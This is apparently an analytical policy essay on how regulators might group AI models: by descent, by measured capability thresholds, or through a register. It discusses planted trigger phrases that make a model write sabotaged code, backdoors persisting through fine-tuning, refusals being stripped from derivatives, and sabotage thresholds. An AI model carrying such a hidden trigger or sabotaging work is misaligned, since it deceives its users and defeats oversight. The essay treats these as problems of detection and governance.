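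A record of descent also helps people find defects that appear only in response to an input no tester would think of. A trigger made of any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion phrases, so ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding it. But once somebody has found the phrase in one model, checking another model for it takes minutes. Experiments cited by Chang and colleagues have shown that planted behaviours can survive later training, so the models most likely to respond to the phrase are relatives of the one in which it was found. Anyone with a record of descent can identify those relatives and check them.

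A third argument concerns speed. After an incident, responders need a list of models to check. Testing thousands of candidates to produce one would take too long, but a record of descent supplies it immediately. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found 419 fine-tuned derivatives, few enough for a team to check. The true number is probably higher, because the count relied on uploaders' tags to identify each model's parent. The paper also found over 1,200 deployed applications that used flagged models, which a list of descendants would leave out.

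A record of weights also wouldn't help when the problem is in the data. Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recounts that this set off a search for the affected models. Cisco's definition would not group those models together, because shared data doesn't count. A regulator would need a separate record of which data each model was trained on.

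The last argument is that grouping models by descent reduces the testing needed to find unsafe ones. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when auditors find a parent model unsafe, they should assign its risk profile to its descendants and examine those first, rather than test every new model from scratch. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from the unsafe parent, and that 40% of those descendants have the defect, compared with 0.1% of the other models. A team that can run 100 tests will find 40 defective models if it tests the descendants, but an average of 0.5 if it picks models at random. Testing only the descendants will miss about ten defective models elsewhere in the repository, and it has no advantage if descendants are no more likely than other models to have the defect.

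Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behave much like their base models. They inferred from this that defects probably pass down a family, but they didn't test whether any had. They also built their family tree by comparing what models write, so a close imitator that shares no weights with the parent could end up in the family. That may not matter much for choosing what to test, but it would matter if a company faced a recall because of its model's place on the tree.

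### From one defect to a presumption about a family

The EU already presumes that a heavily modified model keeps its parent's systemic-risk status. A descent rule could extend that approach to particular defects and to lightly modified derivatives. Suppose a tester finds that P1 writes sabotaged code whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The rule might run as follows.

1. The regulator tries the phrase on P, the parent. In a longer family, it would continue upwards until it reached an ancestor without the defect.
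2. It lists every known descendant of the earliest model that has the defect.
3. It presumes that each of them has the defect too, and tells their makers how to check, starting with the most widely used models.
4. Each maker repairs the model, withdraws it or rebuts the presumption by a deadline.
5. If most of the descendants prove clean, the regulator drops the presumption for the rest.

Finding where a defect began keeps the group of suspect models small. If P is clean, the defect probably entered with P1, and P's other children are no longer suspect. Biologists reason the same way when they work out on which branch mammary glands arose. The direction of descent also matters. If a defect in a model cast as much suspicion on its parents as on its children, a single merge of a Llama descendant with a Qwen descendant would put both entire families under suspicion.

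A maker could rebut the presumption by running the test, which in this case means trying the phrase and close variants many times. It could also show that the regulator had the ancestry wrong, or that its model came from a version of the parent that predates the defect.

Or it could show that its model never received the defective part. Nguyen and colleagues describe a small model for judging the mood of a text, downloaded more than 655,000 times, whose file format can run hidden code when opened. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, but only some kept the dangerous format. A derivative saved in a safer format doesn't have this flaw, even if its weights came from the flawed parent.

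The presumption is much harder to rebut when the hazard is vague, such as a tendency to deceive users. A maker can't prove that its model never deceives, so a regulator that demanded such proof would in effect ban the family. The presumption is fair only if the regulator says in advance which test results are enough to rebut it.

### Whether distillation is descent

Distillation is an awkward fit for a definition based on weights, since the student model receives none of the teacher's weights. Cisco still counts the teacher as an ancestor, presumably because its answers shaped the student's weights. But Chang and colleagues explain that Cisco counts only "formal" distillation, and that training on synthetic data alone does not currently qualify.

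In formal distillation, as engineers usually use the term, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A student trained on synthetic data sees only the text that the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.2 and "perhaps" 0.1. In formal distillation the student sees all three numbers, whereas with synthetic data it sees one word, drawn at those odds. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, formal distillation trains the student to reduce

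−Σ p(x) log q(x)

With synthetic data, training reduces −log q(x) for each token the teacher wrote. The average of this loss over many answers to the same prompt comes to the same sum as in formal distillation. Learning from text is noisier and slower, but it pushes the student towards the same target. A student trained on a huge amount of one teacher's text could therefore take more from that teacher than a student that was briefly distilled, yet only the second would count as a descendant.

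There is still a good reason to exclude synthetic data. Machine-generated text is now so common on the web that, if training on any amount of it counted as descent, almost every recent model would descend from ChatGPT, and the family would be too large to be useful. Cisco lists synthetic data among the open questions it expects to revisit.

A dispute between the United States and China shows why a model's descent matters. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests. The agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. Some details are hard to reconcile. For example, the agencies listed Claude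 Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had used by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025.

The agencies called all of this distillation, which Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* defines to include any training on another model's outputs. But they also wrote that DeepSeek's aim was "to generate synthetic training data". If the other campaigns had the same aim, then under Cisco's definition none of the six companies' models became a descendant of an American model through these campaigns, even if every accusation is true.

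Suppose Anthropic discovered a hidden defect in Claude Fable 5. If training on synthetic data counted as descent, a regulator would presume that Kimi-K3 and every model fine-tuned from it shared the defect, and Moonshot would have to check. Under Cisco's definition, nobody would have to check, even though checking would be wise if the agencies are right about how much data Moonshot took.

A good test result for the teacher should not create a presumption in the student's favour. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals and that their makers can strip out the safety protections.

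China's commerce ministry rejected the September accusations as groundless. It called distillation a neutral and common technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended the practice as standard at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

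Beijing's counter-claim has some support in public documents. Of the 46 Nemotron models from the American company NVIDIA that Chang and colleagues compared by behaviour, 27 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models. NVIDIA also documents using Qwen models to write training data. Under Cisco's definition, those 27 models descend from a Chinese model, while Kimi-K3 does not descend from Claude. NVIDIA built on weights that Alibaba had published, whereas the US agencies say the Chinese companies broke the American firms' terms of use. That difference matters to both governments, but a hidden defect would pass to a student whether or not the teacher's owner had agreed.

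Chang and colleagues also found tentative evidence that synthetic data makes a model behave more like the model that generated the data. For ten Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on its own weights, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the nearest neighbours in behaviour, against 14.9% expected by chance. When the researchers compared weights instead, for nine such models, Qwen's share was 11.9%, close to the 12.0% expected by chance. Training on text generated by Qwen would explain this pattern, but the researchers could not rule out differences between the two collections of models they used.

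The amount of this kind of influence varies widely. In one example from the Reuters report, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Under a yes-or-no definition of descent, this would count the same as training on billions of tokens, which would be strange. It would be better to record training on another model's writing as a separate kind of link, as Chang and colleagues do in their list of what regulators may need to know about a model's supply chain. A regulator could then presume that a link through weights passes on any defect in the weights, and that a link through text passes on only the defects that text can carry.

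Formal distillation can also be hard to prove. Cisco's tool for comparing weights misclassified only 4 of 111 test pairs, but the errors included one involving a heavily distilled model, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

### Origin and behaviour

Critics of grouping models by descent object that models harm people through their behavior, which a regulator can't determine from ancestry alone. P and P1 have almost the same weights, but one refuses nearly all harmful requests and the other refuses hardly any. A regulator who knew only their ancestry would treat them alike.

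Defenders of grouping by descent can accept all of this. Chang and colleagues themselves write that lineage can reveal a pathway by which a trait might persist, but that only separate security and behavioural testing can show whether it did. On this view, descent is a way to choose which models to test.

Descent still matters after a test, because a clean result is less reassuring for a model that was a strong suspect. Take the earlier figures, with a 40% chance of the defect in a descendant and 0.1% in any other model, and a test that catches nine defective models in ten and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a descendant has the defect despite passing is

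(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.0625

or one in sixteen. For an unrelated model that passes the same test, it is about one in ten thousand. A regulator who ignored ancestry would treat the two results as equally good, when the descendant clearly needs another test.

This reply works only because tests are expensive and miss some defects. If tests were cheap and caught every defect, a regulator could test every model and ignore descent.

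## The case for grouping AI models by measured traits

People who want to group AI models by their traits think regulators should rely on testing as far as they can, even though tests cost money and miss some defects. In their view, a model does harm through what it can do and what it tends to do, and its ancestry matters only because it affects these. A class of dangerous models should therefore contain the models that have the dangerous trait, whoever made them.

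Suppose a company pretrains a model from scratch, without any contact with P, and it gets the same scores as P on every test. Someone who wants help with a weapon could use either model. If a regulator restricted only P and its descendants, it would treat P's developer unfairly, and the same help would still be available from the other model. Or suppose the developer of one of P's descendants has thoroughly removed the dangerous knowledge. The model's ancestry will never change, so under a rule based purely on descent, the developer gains nothing from removing it. A regulator can let developers use test results to rebut the presumption that P's descendants are dangerous, but then the decision depends on a measured trait.

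Testing also works on a model whose history is secret, lost or misreported. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) could still include the model because the analysis required only its scores on standard tests.

### Who sorts models this way

Before the European Commission issued its 2025 guidelines, it asked the public whether training compute was the best available measure of a model's generality and capabilities. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission, answered that capability evaluations were "the best metric". It accepted compute for now, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and companies need legal certainty, but warned that a compute threshold would cover too many models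 and miss large gains that developers can make with little compute. The submission also called for the EU's higher threshold to be raised tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations, so whoever wrote it probably had something to gain. The point about gains from little compute still holds, since S is nearly as capable as P and, by the Commission's count, took less than a seventh of the compute.

The leading AI companies' safety policies also sort models mainly by capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to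 equipment, make one without human intervention. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development.

OpenAI first put a model, Astra, in the Critical class in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it said further testing had convinced it that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A few weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced closer monitoring whenever "models of Sol capability or higher" use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The models this phrase covers form a grade in Huxley's sense, with the capability of Sol, another OpenAI model, as the minimum. A model from an unrelated pretraining run would belong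 to the grade if it were capable enough, while a much weaker model pruned from Sol would not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers, and one concerns AI that could carry out catastrophic sabotage. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach, so Anthropic calls all four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two identical copies of a model could fall on opposite sides of the sabotage threshold if one ran inside a major AI company and the other on a student's laptop. Google DeepMind's framework has also relied on thresholds, called critical capability levels. GovAI, an AI policy research group, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have served as a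 foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

Companies rely partly on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests in advance, but a committee weighs the results alongside other evidence, such as expert testing. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

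OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. This amounts to dropping the refusal score from the four-model table, as the European Commission does. OpenAI then assesses the safeguards separately. Outside testers can make such a version themselves if the model's weights are public, but otherwise they need the developer's help. Testing therefore depends more on the developer's cooperation than on its records.

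OpenAI also uses descent to save work. It ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. The EU, by contrast, presumes that a heavily modified model inherits its parent's systemic risk.

### From a table of scores to a profile

To compare models by their traits, a researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. With dozens of tests, the rows are hard to compare by eye, and many of the columns are nearly redundant, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Principal component analysis is a standard way to reduce the number of columns. It first finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models, called the first component. Each later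 component is a weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier components.

The cyber and biology scores of the four invented models show how this works. Both scores average 6 across the models, so the differences from the average are (1, 1) for P and P1, (−3, −2) for Q and (1, 0) for S. The first component is then

0.82 × cyber + 0.57 × biology

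which gives 9.7 for P and P1, 9.2 for S and 4.7 for Q. It accounts for 97% of the variance (the total of the squared differences from the average), so one number does nearly the same work as two.

Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 base models from 21 series, such as the three sizes of Llama-2. They used eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly a measure of general ability, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these components, its score on benchmark i is approximately

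Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ₁S₁ + γᵢ₂S₂ + γᵢ₃S₃

where the γs are weights that belong to the benchmark and are the same for every model. A model's capability profile thus shrinks from eight numbers to three.

Ruan and colleagues then used the three numbers to predict how models would do on other, harder tasks, with the formula

accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

where the βs and α are fitted separately for each task. The curve is S-shaped, so accuracy stays near zero for weak models, climbs quickly and then levels off. In the main test, the researchers fitted it to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. On tasks where other researchers had thought that ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against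 20 newer models, with good results. All these models are weak by today's standards, but the method doesn't depend on that.

The same work helps explain why training compute is a rough guide to ability. Within one series, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight line), but some series gained much more ability than others from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore converted each model's capability into the compute a Llama-2 model would have needed to match it. A regulator could keep a threshold stated in operations and apply it to a converted figure like this, which would put S close to P even though S took little compute to train.

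However, principal component analysis gives the most weight to whatever varies most among the models in the table, which may not be what is most dangerous. Adding the refusal scores to the four-model table makes the first component almost entirely a measure of refusal, with a weight of 0.95 on refusal and about −0.2 on each of the other two scores. If all four models were equally good at explaining how to grow a pathogen, their scores for that skill would not vary, so the profile would not include it.

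### Scales based on what a question demands

A different approach, called ADeLe, rates the questions before it rates the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

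The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample by hand and agreed on a level for each question, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The team then ran 15 models on the questions. For each scale, it fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's results, which in its simplest form is

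chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the curve, the team used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one it was measuring.

Unlike an average score, an ability of this kind does not fall when a test includes more hard questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used to measure its knowledge of natural science, and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. A threshold set on the ability would therefore be harder to game by choosing easy or hard questions. Zhou and colleagues also calculate each model's abilities from its own results alone,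 whereas the components in an analysis like Ruan's can shift when new models are added.

Once questions and models are on the same scales, a tester can compare them directly. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strong third ability doesn't make up for that. For real predictions, the researchers trained a small program for each model. The program estimated the chance of success from the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

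They scored the predictions by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Questions predicted | Right order, on average |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 81% |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 75% |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. For each model, it also took 300 hours of computing time on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the program based on demands. These predictions could help a regulator decide which models to test on a dangerous task, but they are too weak to clear a model without testing, since even in the best case they put about one pair in six in the wrong order.

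Zhou and colleagues also profiled four small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model, R1, by training them on R1's answers. These models did clearly better at reasoning, even at 7 billion weights, but small and distilled models generally scored lower on knowledge. Distillation may therefore transfer a model's way of working through a problem more easily than its store of facts. A regulator worried about hacking and one worried about expert knowledge of pathogens could reasonably put the same distilled model in different classes.

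None of the 18 scales measures a hazard directly. The natural science scale covers astronomy as well as microbiology, so an ability of 4.3 on it is little evidence of what a model knows about pathogens. Zhou and colleagues designed the method so that others could add scales, including ones for tendencies that affect safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe questions and scales in research on measuring tendencies. Tendencies are harder to put on such a scale because a model can refuse too much as well as too little, whereas more reasoning ability nearly always helps it solve a problem.

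### The trouble with overall similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" that how alike two things are depends on which properties matter to the person comparing them. His argument is an objection to using the models' profiles to group them by overall similarity, as Sokal and Sneath did with organisms. One of his examples is the luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander might group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Two bags can be alike for the pilot and completely different for the passenger, and inspecting the bags further won't show which of them is right.

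Counting every property to avoid choosing among them does not work. Goodman pointed this out, and the physicist Satosi Watanabe had published a general proof in 1969. Each property can be treated as the group of things that have it. Three models, P, P1 and S, can form eight groups, because each model is either in a group or out of it, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Every one of these groups can be described using the models' scores in the four-model table.

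| Group | A property that picks it out |
|---|---|
| None of them | Cyber score of 10 |
| P | Refusal score of 9 and biology score of 7 |
| P1 | Refusal score of 1 |
| S | Biology score of 6 |
| P and P1 | Biology score of 7 |
| P and S | Refusal score of 9 |
| P1 and S | Refusal score of 1 or biology score of 6 |
| All three | Cyber score of 7 |

P and S are together in exactly two groups, the one with only them and the one with all three models. The same is true of P and P1, and of P1 and S, so by this count every pair is equally alike. The result holds for any number of models, because n models can form 2ⁿ groups and any given pair is together in 2ⁿ⁻² of them. It is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

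Most people will want to exclude "refusal score of 1 or biology score of 6" because it looks like a trick rather than a real property. Excluding it is sensible, but it requires deciding that some properties count more than others. The theorem shows that such a decision is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that all such decisions are equally good.

This is why dropping the refusal score was enough to change P's nearest neighbour from S to P1. A longer list of tests wouldn't settle which pairing is correct, because a list of every possible property would make all the pairs tie. Zhou and colleagues also had to choose what to measure. They adapted most of their 18 scales from an existing list of capabilities, drawn partly from human psychology, and left out abilities such as hearing that don't apply to language models. Those choices were reasonable for explaining test results, but somebody sorting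 models by danger would probably choose differently.

### Thresholds on chosen hazards

People who favour grouping by traits can accept all of this and reply that regulators don't need overall similarity. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know which models are good enough at hacking to be dangerous, and it doesn't matter how alike those models are in other ways. For a hazard h, the class is simply

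all models m for which xₕ(m) ≥ tₕ

where xₕ(m) is the model's score on that hazard and tₕ is the threshold. With a threshold of 6 for cyber skill, the class contains P, P1 and S. With a threshold of 7 for biology, it contains P and P1 but not S. A model can be in several classes at once, and nobody has to work out how many points of biology are worth one point of refusal. Rescaling a test, which could change P's nearest neighbour, leaves the class as it was, provided that the regulator rescales the threshold too.

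This seems a good answer to Goodman and Watanabe, but it still requires somebody to choose the hazards and thresholds and be able to defend them. The companies have not all made the same choices. OpenAI has a separate threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra crossed. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so a model whose only dangerous skill was hacking would be in OpenAI's highest class and might be in none of Anthropic's. Anthropic says it handles some other risks through separate policies, so it would not necessarily ignore such a model.

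OpenAI at least publishes its reasons. It tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure it;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- the harm was not already possible with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo.

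In 2025, OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework because it did not fit these criteria, and said its usage rules would cover it instead. A critic could argue that the criteria are wrong because, for example, harm to elections can be severe even if it builds up slowly. A trait-based system should encourage this kind of argument. Using a clustering program that gave every test equal weight would also have involved a choice about how much persuasion matters, but nobody would have had to defend that choice.

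The details of a rule can also make it depend on overall similarity. A draft of the EU's code of practice let companies skip some safety work for a model derived from one that had already been through the process, provided that the new model scored no higher than its parent on any leading test of general ability. The submission to the EU consultation proposed a looser condition, that the new model score no higher in most of the relevant categories. It suggested six, including mathematics and science, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Because this condition measures overall similarity, a derivative could meet it by being slightly worse than its parent in four categories, even if it were far better at acting autonomously and writing software, the two that matter most for hacking. The draft's other conditions might still exclude such a model, since they ruled out changes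 that could reasonably be expected to raise its abilities.

Of OpenAI's five criteria, the requirement that a capability be measurable is probably the hardest to get around. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of areas for further research partly because nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. A model with a secret trigger phrase is harder to classify. Until somebody finds the phrase, the model may get the same scores as a clean one on every test, in which case a threshold on any of those scores will put both in the same class.

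## The case for combining the two, or for doing without classes

Each method misses cases that the other catches, so one obvious response is to use both. A capability threshold can miss a hidden trigger phrase, and a record of descent doesn't show that P1 has lost the refusals that P still has.

### Descent by default

Mayr's school did this when it accepted that birds came from reptiles but gave them a class of their own. A regulator's version would put every model in its parent's group and move it out only if its traits had changed enough. A model m descended from a would stay in a's group unless

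d(m, a) > c

where d measures how far the two models' traits differ and c is the cut-off.

Somebody has to choose which scores to compare and what cut-off to use. On all three scores in the invented example, P1 is at distance 8 from P, so any cut-off below 8 excludes it. On cyber skill and biology alone, the distance is 0, so every cut-off includes it. The regulator also has to decide which model to measure from. Suppose the cut-off is 3 and four developers in turn each lower the refusal score by 2, from 9 down to 1. Each model is only 2 away from its parent, but the last is 8 away from P. The regulator would catch this by measuring from the last version that anybody tested thoroughly.

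Biologists have tried to quantify such a rule. Tod Stuessy and a colleague proposed "patrocladistics", which groups organisms by both the branching of the tree and the amount of change along its branches. A botanist's blog post, *Aubert's analysis of phylogenetic terminology, part 7* (2016), criticises them for letting users weight the two however they found helpful. Its main objection is that evolution is gradual. Anyone who claims that one order of insects gave rise to another has to draw the line between a species and its immediate descendant, which might differ only by an extra antenna segment and the colouring of the wings, even though an equally small difference elsewhere on the tree separates two species of the same genus. Cladists avoid the problem because they always keep a new branch inside the old group, and they need only one new trait to mark a subgroup.

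Aubert, whose paper the post criticises, replied in the comments with the example of two lakes joined by a short river. The water is continuous, but one can still draw a line where the river enters the second lake, and it would be odd to call the second lake part of the first. The botanist wasn't persuaded, and asked which traits to measure and how fast a change had to be. *Alternative Paraphyletic classifications*, a teaching page from Memorial University, makes the same complaint, that groups leaving out some descendants need "arbitrary decisions" about which traits matter.

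The point about gradual change is weaker for AI models, because a regulator classifies released files and there may be none between P and P1. But anyone can create any number of intermediate models by averaging the two models' weights in different proportions, and a developer could choose a proportion that puts the result just on the favourable side of the cut-off.

Arbitrary lines are also less of a problem in law than in science, since a regulator can choose a cut-off based on the cost of mistakes. If a reliable test costs $20,000 and a missed defect does $1 million of damage on average, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect is above 2%. People will dispute the $1 million estimate, but the size of the damage matters to the decision.

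The bigger difficulty is that a model that leaves its parent's group leaves it for every purpose. P1 would leave P's group because it has lost its refusals. If somebody then found a trigger phrase in P, a recall of P's group would miss P1, which very probably has the same trigger. It would be safer to let models leave for one hazard at a time. If a developer removed a model's dangerous biology knowledge, the model would leave the group for biology but stay in it for triggers.

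### Different classes for different purposes

If a model can belong to a group for one hazard and not for another, governance may not need a main classification at all. In a passage that his critic Robert Wilson quotes, the philosopher John Dupré writes that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution, and that the best way depends partly on the purpose. Dupré calls this view promiscuous realism. It is realism because the groups reflect real differences between things, and promiscuous because there are many equally real ways to group them. An encyclopedia entry from ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, gives the example of carpenters, who need a classification of wood that suits their work.

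People define AI for different purposes too. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* separates definitions meant for building AI, studying its effects and regulating it. It suggests that definitions based on impacts or capabilities usually suit regulation better than those based on design.

Chang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to rules about a model's country of origin. Such rules usually depend on where the publisher is based, but they can serve at least four aims, each requiring different evidence. The last column of the table applies their distinctions to one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, assuming an American hospital runs it on its own computers.

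| Aim | Evidence needed | The hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent remote access, data theft or a foreign shutdown | Who hosts, owns and can update the model, and what data it sends out | No concern about Alibaba unless it has some channel to the hospital's system |
| Find inherited flaws | History of the weights and data, models used in training, inspection of the files, tests of behaviour | Belongs with Qwen |
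| Reduce dependence on a supplier | Critical upstream models, data, infrastructure and licences, and whether substitutes exist | Depends on how easily NVIDIA could switch to another base model |
| Apply sanctions or industrial policy | The publisher's legal identity and jurisdiction | Counts as American |

If the hospital downloaded an original Qwen model instead, the last row would change to Chinese, but the first row would stay the same. A ban on Chinese publishers would therefore block the original and allow the derivative, although Alibaba could not reach either model and both might have the same flaw. Such a ban may be fine as industrial policy, but it makes little sense as a defence against inherited flaws.

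Some of these facts can also change while the weights stay the same. A new host, a remote update or a different system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) can change who controls a model or how it behaves.

Critics often object that pluralism gives no help in choosing between classifications, because it counts every grouping that picks out some pattern as equally legitimate. This problem seems less serious for regulators than for biologists, because a statute normally has a stated aim, and regulators can judge a grouping by whether it serves that aim.

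Separate classifications are harder to keep apart when a problem involves more than one of them. Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous realism*, makes this point in reply to Wilson. If microbiologists and ornithologists sort organisms by different principles, ecologists have to use both sets of groups, because they study how very different organisms interact. Dupré takes this as support for pluralism, but it is also a practical burden. An investigator who finds a trigger phrase in a model hosted abroad has to match an entry on a list of descendants with one on a list of hosts. Dupré later defended a single general-purpose classification, partly so that biologists could communicate. For AI, a shared identifier for each model file might be enough.

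### A register instead of classes

Shared identifiers would let people store the facts about each model and group the models only when they need to. Felsenstein, who developed statistical methods for working out evolutionary trees, holds a similar view of biology. In *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics*, Felsenstein (2001) wrote that the trees are what matter and that "it is nearly irrelevant how they are then used in taxonomy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felsenstein later named this position the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school" and said that systematists had already joined it by their actions.

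Many systematists disliked this. The biologist Mike Sanderson, reviewing Felsenstein's 2004 textbook, called the dismissal of classification "badly out of touch with reality" and pointed to the fierce arguments at the time over new rules for naming clades. Felsenstein replied in *Reviews of "Inferring Phylogenies"* that those arguments only showed that systematists had their priorities wrong, since they made little use of higher groups in their daily work. Gnoli objects that people still need classes to find scientific information.

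The AI counterpart would be a register with an entry for each model, listing its parents, how its developer made it, and its test results. The model bill of materials that Chang and colleagues describe would supply much of this, though test results would have to be added. It can record base models, merges, major datasets, the models that wrote synthetic data or acted as teachers, licences, and anyone who can still access or update the model after release.

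If a tester found a trigger in P1, the regulator would search the register for every model descended from P1's weights. If a new hacking threat appeared, it would search for models with a cyber score of 6 or more and find P, P1 and S. The two lists could differ, and the regulator would not have to decide which one was the real family.

In replying to Sanderson, Felsenstein also wrote that clades are hard to infer with any certainty, and wondered whether Sanderson was too confident about them. A register can record uncertainty about descent, such as a 70% chance that one model descends from another, whereas a fixed class has to include the model or leave it out.

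I don't think this gets rid of classes altogether, because developers need to know their duties in advance. A company can't budget for security without knowing what the regulator will search for next year. The law would have to fix some searches beforehand, such as "every model with a cyber score of 6 or more", and each of these would define a class. But a legislature could change the searches without anyone having to rebuild the records.

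The register would also need a rule about what gets an entry. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the register would be unusable if each one needed its own entry. But if only "new models" needed entries, regulators would again have to decide when a changed model is a new one.

### Regulating the developer

One way to avoid that question is to attach legal duties to companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for doing this for the most advanced AI. Its sample statute covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

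A covered company would report, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. No legal duty would depend on where one model ended and the next began, so the company would have to report such a decision whether it described it as releasing a new model, changing an old one or connecting a model to a new system.

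Part of their case is that a model is too small a unit to regulate. The same weights can do better on many tasks when given more computing time. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have one model that is very good at acting on its own but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that has the knowledge. Scoring each model separately could miss what the pair can do. Other risks, such as a spy among the staff or the theft of a secret training method, have little to do with any model's traits. Banking law often regulates the institution for similar reasons, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

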